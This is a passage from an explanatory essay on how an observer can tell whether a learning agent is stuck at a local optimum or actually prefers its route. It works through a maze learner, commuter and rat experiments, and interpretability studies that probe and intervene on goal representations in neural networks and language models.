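| Place it at right-right | Stays | Stays |
| Offer both outcomes at a single junction | Takes the right-right outcome | Takes the left-left outcome |
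| Close left-left and reopen it when p reaches 0.5 | Goes on to right-right | Returns to left-left |
| Replace the reward for left-left with a penalty | Leaves left-left | Leaves left-left |
| Examine how it values the routes | Values right-right more, if it represents values at all | Values left-left more, if it represents values at all |

### Midway starts and restarts

At p = 0.5, the slope of the expected payoff is +6 under the true rewards and −6 under the swapped ones. In this maze, the slope at this point equals the reward for right-right minus the reward for left-left. If each step is one hundredth of the slope, the first step takes the learner to 0.56 or to 0.44, so the observer can tell the two hypotheses apart almost at once. Any start between 2/7 and 5/7 would also separate them.

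The midpoint is less reliable when one solution is harder to reach. Suppose a left turn at the first junction earned 4, and only five right turns in a row earned 10. If p is the probability of turning right at each junction, the expected payoff would be 10p⁵ + 4(1 − p), which has a slope of about −0.9 at p = 0.5. The learner would therefore move towards the left turn, and an observer who relied on the midpoint would wrongly conclude that this route earned more.

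Random restarts do not depend on a single starting point. In the two-junction maze, a random start leads to right-right with probability 5/7 under the true rewards and 2/7 under the swapped ones. Each restart that ends at right-right multiplies the odds for the true rewards by 2.5, and each that ends at left-left divides them by 2.5. If seven out of ten end at right-right, the odds for the true rewards are

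2.5⁷ / 2.5³ = 2.5⁴

or about 39 to 1. The learner Ben watched also started at random and ended at left-left, so including it lowers the odds to about 16 to 1. Ten restarts can mislead, but if the true rewards hold, they favour the swapped ones only about 4 per cent of the time.

The most common result is not always the best solution, so the observer has to compare the results with what each hypothesis predicts. In the maze that requires five right turns, 53 per cent of random starts lead to the worse route. If the rewards were swapped, 84 per cent would lead to that route, so a large number of restarts could distinguish the hypotheses.

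Researchers ran a test of this kind when they opened both branches of the bridge together for fresh ant colonies. But each fresh colony, like each restarted neural network, is a new agent. Suppose an engineer trains the cheetah nine more times and every copy runs upright. If the copies are also faster, she has good evidence that the first one got stuck. But she has learned little about the first one's goal, since copies trained on the same reward might acquire different goals. Starting a learner midway has the same limitation, because the experimenter replaces the policy she wanted to understand.

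### Showing the learner the better route

Placing the learner at right-right and seeing whether it stays can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because it stays under both. At p = 1 the slope is +20 under the true rewards and +8 under the swapped ones, so lowering p slightly reduces the payoff in either case. An observer who took this as evidence that the learner prefers right-right would be repeating Ada's mistake at the other end of the maze.

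The same test does work on a learner that only lacks information, because after one right-right trip it keeps taking that route only if the trip earned more than left-left. Telling a person about the better option can have the same effect, although some people at the money machine distrusted the hint.

For a learner that follows the slope of its expected payoff, the experimenter can place each outcome a single turn away. Suppose a right turn earns 10, a left turn earns 4, and the learner turns right with probability p. The expected payoff is 10p + 4(1 − p), which has a slope of 6 for every p, so the learner comes to go right wherever it starts. If the rewards are swapped, the slope is always −6 and it comes to go left.

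*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) builds a general method from such choices. The observer first offers the agent pairs of situations to find the ones it values most and least. She then offers it a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble between those two extremes, adjusting the odds until she finds where its choice switches. The paper proves that this recovers the reward to any desired precision, apart from its units and any constant added to every situation's reward. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

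Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, so it does not cover a stuck agent. But an agent is less likely to get stuck on a choice between two adjacent outcomes than in a maze. They also consider an experimenter who can only move the walls of a grid, where an agent could get stuck again in each new layout.

### Closing the usual route

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of two days. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow people who had commuted by Tube on every non-strike working day in a four-week period. When the stations reopened, some commuters kept to the routes they had found during the strike.

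Both routes were then available, so Larcom and colleagues infer that these commuters preferred the new one and had not been travelling by their best route before. An observer who assumed that the old route was their best would have looked for a hidden attraction in it. The effect was stronger in areas where the Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that poor information was part of the cause. The new routes might have become habits, but the researchers consider two days too short for that. The choice of commuters who went back is harder to interpret, because they may have preferred the old route or tried only a worse one.

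The length of the closure matters for the maze learner because, unlike a commuter, it cannot return to its old route in one step. Suppose left-left earns nothing while it is closed, and the learner starts from p = 0.01. Under the true rewards, p grows by 20 per cent with each adjustment and passes 0.5 after 22 adjustments. Under the swapped rewards, p grows by 8 per cent and takes 51 adjustments to pass 0.5. If the experimenter reopens left-left as soon as p passes 0.5, the learner goes on to right-right under the true rewards but returns to left-left under the swapped ones. If she waits until p reaches 1, the learner stays at right-right under either set of rewards. A learner at exactly p = 0 never turns right, so its slope is zero while left-left is closed, and p does not change.

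### Changing what an outcome is worth

The agent keeps learning in all these tests, so they show which objective it improves on. To find out whether the agent is currently acting to bring about an outcome, an experimenter has to change the value of that outcome without letting the agent relearn its behaviour.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever to earn one food and received a second food whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the other food, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they let both groups press the lever but delivered no food.

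The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. They had not received that food for pressing since it became unpleasant, so they must have connected the lever with that particular food. If pressing had been a habit, performed regardless of its outcome, both groups should have pressed equally. General sickness does not explain the difference, because the experimenters had also given the control group an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong.

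Rats do not always pass this test. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite evidence that pressing becomes insensitive to the food's value after enough training, as well as a study with contrary results. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* describes rats that regularly chose a lever for saccharin over one for cocaine. After three days of pairing saccharin with illness, their intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. In a test without rewards, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as did rats without the aversion. An observer who inferred from these presses that the rats wanted saccharin would have been wrong, though the rats had probably liked it when the habit formed.

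However, a failed test does not always indicate a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar solution. They made some rats ill straight after a session with the solution and the others six hours later, too late to produce an aversion. In a test without rewards, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the others, but both groups performed the first action about equally often. In another experiment, tasting the solution again before the test reduced the first action too. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat may have to discover by tasting that it no longer likes something before this affects actions earlier in the sequence. They acknowledge that Rescorla found an effect without the extra tasting.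 The tasting explanation fits the saccharin rats less well, because they had drunk saccharin repeatedly while the aversion developed.

Devaluation also cannot reveal a preference for an outcome the agent has never experienced. Suppose a rat always goes left-left for one food and has never found the food at right-right, which it would like much better. If an experimenter makes the left-left food unpleasant, the rat will go there less, provided it was going there for the food. A rat that likes the left-left food best will do the same. Making the right-right food unpleasant will change neither rat's route, since neither knows that food is there.

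*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent in a related way, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The learner at left-left arguably qualifies, because it changes its route when mixed routes start to earn reward. So a system can be an agent in this sense and still be stuck.

### Looking for a goal inside a network

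Researchers often begin by training a probe, a simple function that predicts some feature of the environment or task from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore treats interventions as an important check. In an intervention, researchers change the internal activity and observe the output.

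In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made such changes to a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand region of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Three measures of distance predicted its choice about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing that it would go to the cheese, so the choice depended partly on the layout.

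In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely action where it had to choose a path changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same position. Raising a single one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect, so the researchers concluded that they had not found all the mechanisms involved.

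The interventions show that this agent tended to seek cheese, although the tendency did not always prevail. Someone who had only watched it walk past the cheese might have concluded otherwise. The agent's movement towards the place the researchers had marked is better evidence of a goal than the 11 channels, which may only record where the cheese is. An agent that avoided cheese would also need that information.

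Researchers have also found and altered agents' plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changes to an agent's internal activity could force it to form and carry out particular plans. One type of change succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for changes based on untrained probes. A second type succeeded 56 to 81 per cent of the time. Similar methods might show whether a stuck planner ever considers the better route.

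An agent with a false picture of its surroundings can also seem to have another goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the researchers decoded a language model's rough internal map of a grid as it moved towards a target. On average, 58 per cent of its mistaken moves would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than indifference to the target. However, the model had only four moves to choose from, so some mistakes would have matched the map by chance. Changing a single layer's activity also had no effect on its moves, so it remains unclear whether the model was using the map.

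In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model lists of two to four programming tasks. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier text, and the researchers found 122 whose output represented the next task. They could usually extract a description of that task in words from the output before the model began writing the code. When they copied the output into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same task in that language.

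The model seemed to keep rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far. It did not carry this representation forward from word to word. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues say this can count as a goal if the definition lets an agent retrieve its goal whenever it needs it, but not if a goal has to be a single state that lasts until the agent achieves it. In James's terms, the model could vary its means, but models of this size did not reliably persist when they met obstacles.

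Because the tasks in this experiment were also in the prompt, the result shows only that a model can represent an aim someone has given it. It is harder to establish that a model represents an aim nobody wrote down. Failing to find a representation of a goal does not show that an agent isn't directed at one. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

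None of these studies examined an agent known to be at a local optimum. It would be most useful to learn how such an agent values an outcome it never pursues, but it may have no such value. The maze learner's policy, for example, is a single number, p, which is 0 at left-left under either set of rewards, so inspecting the policy could not distinguish the two hypotheses.
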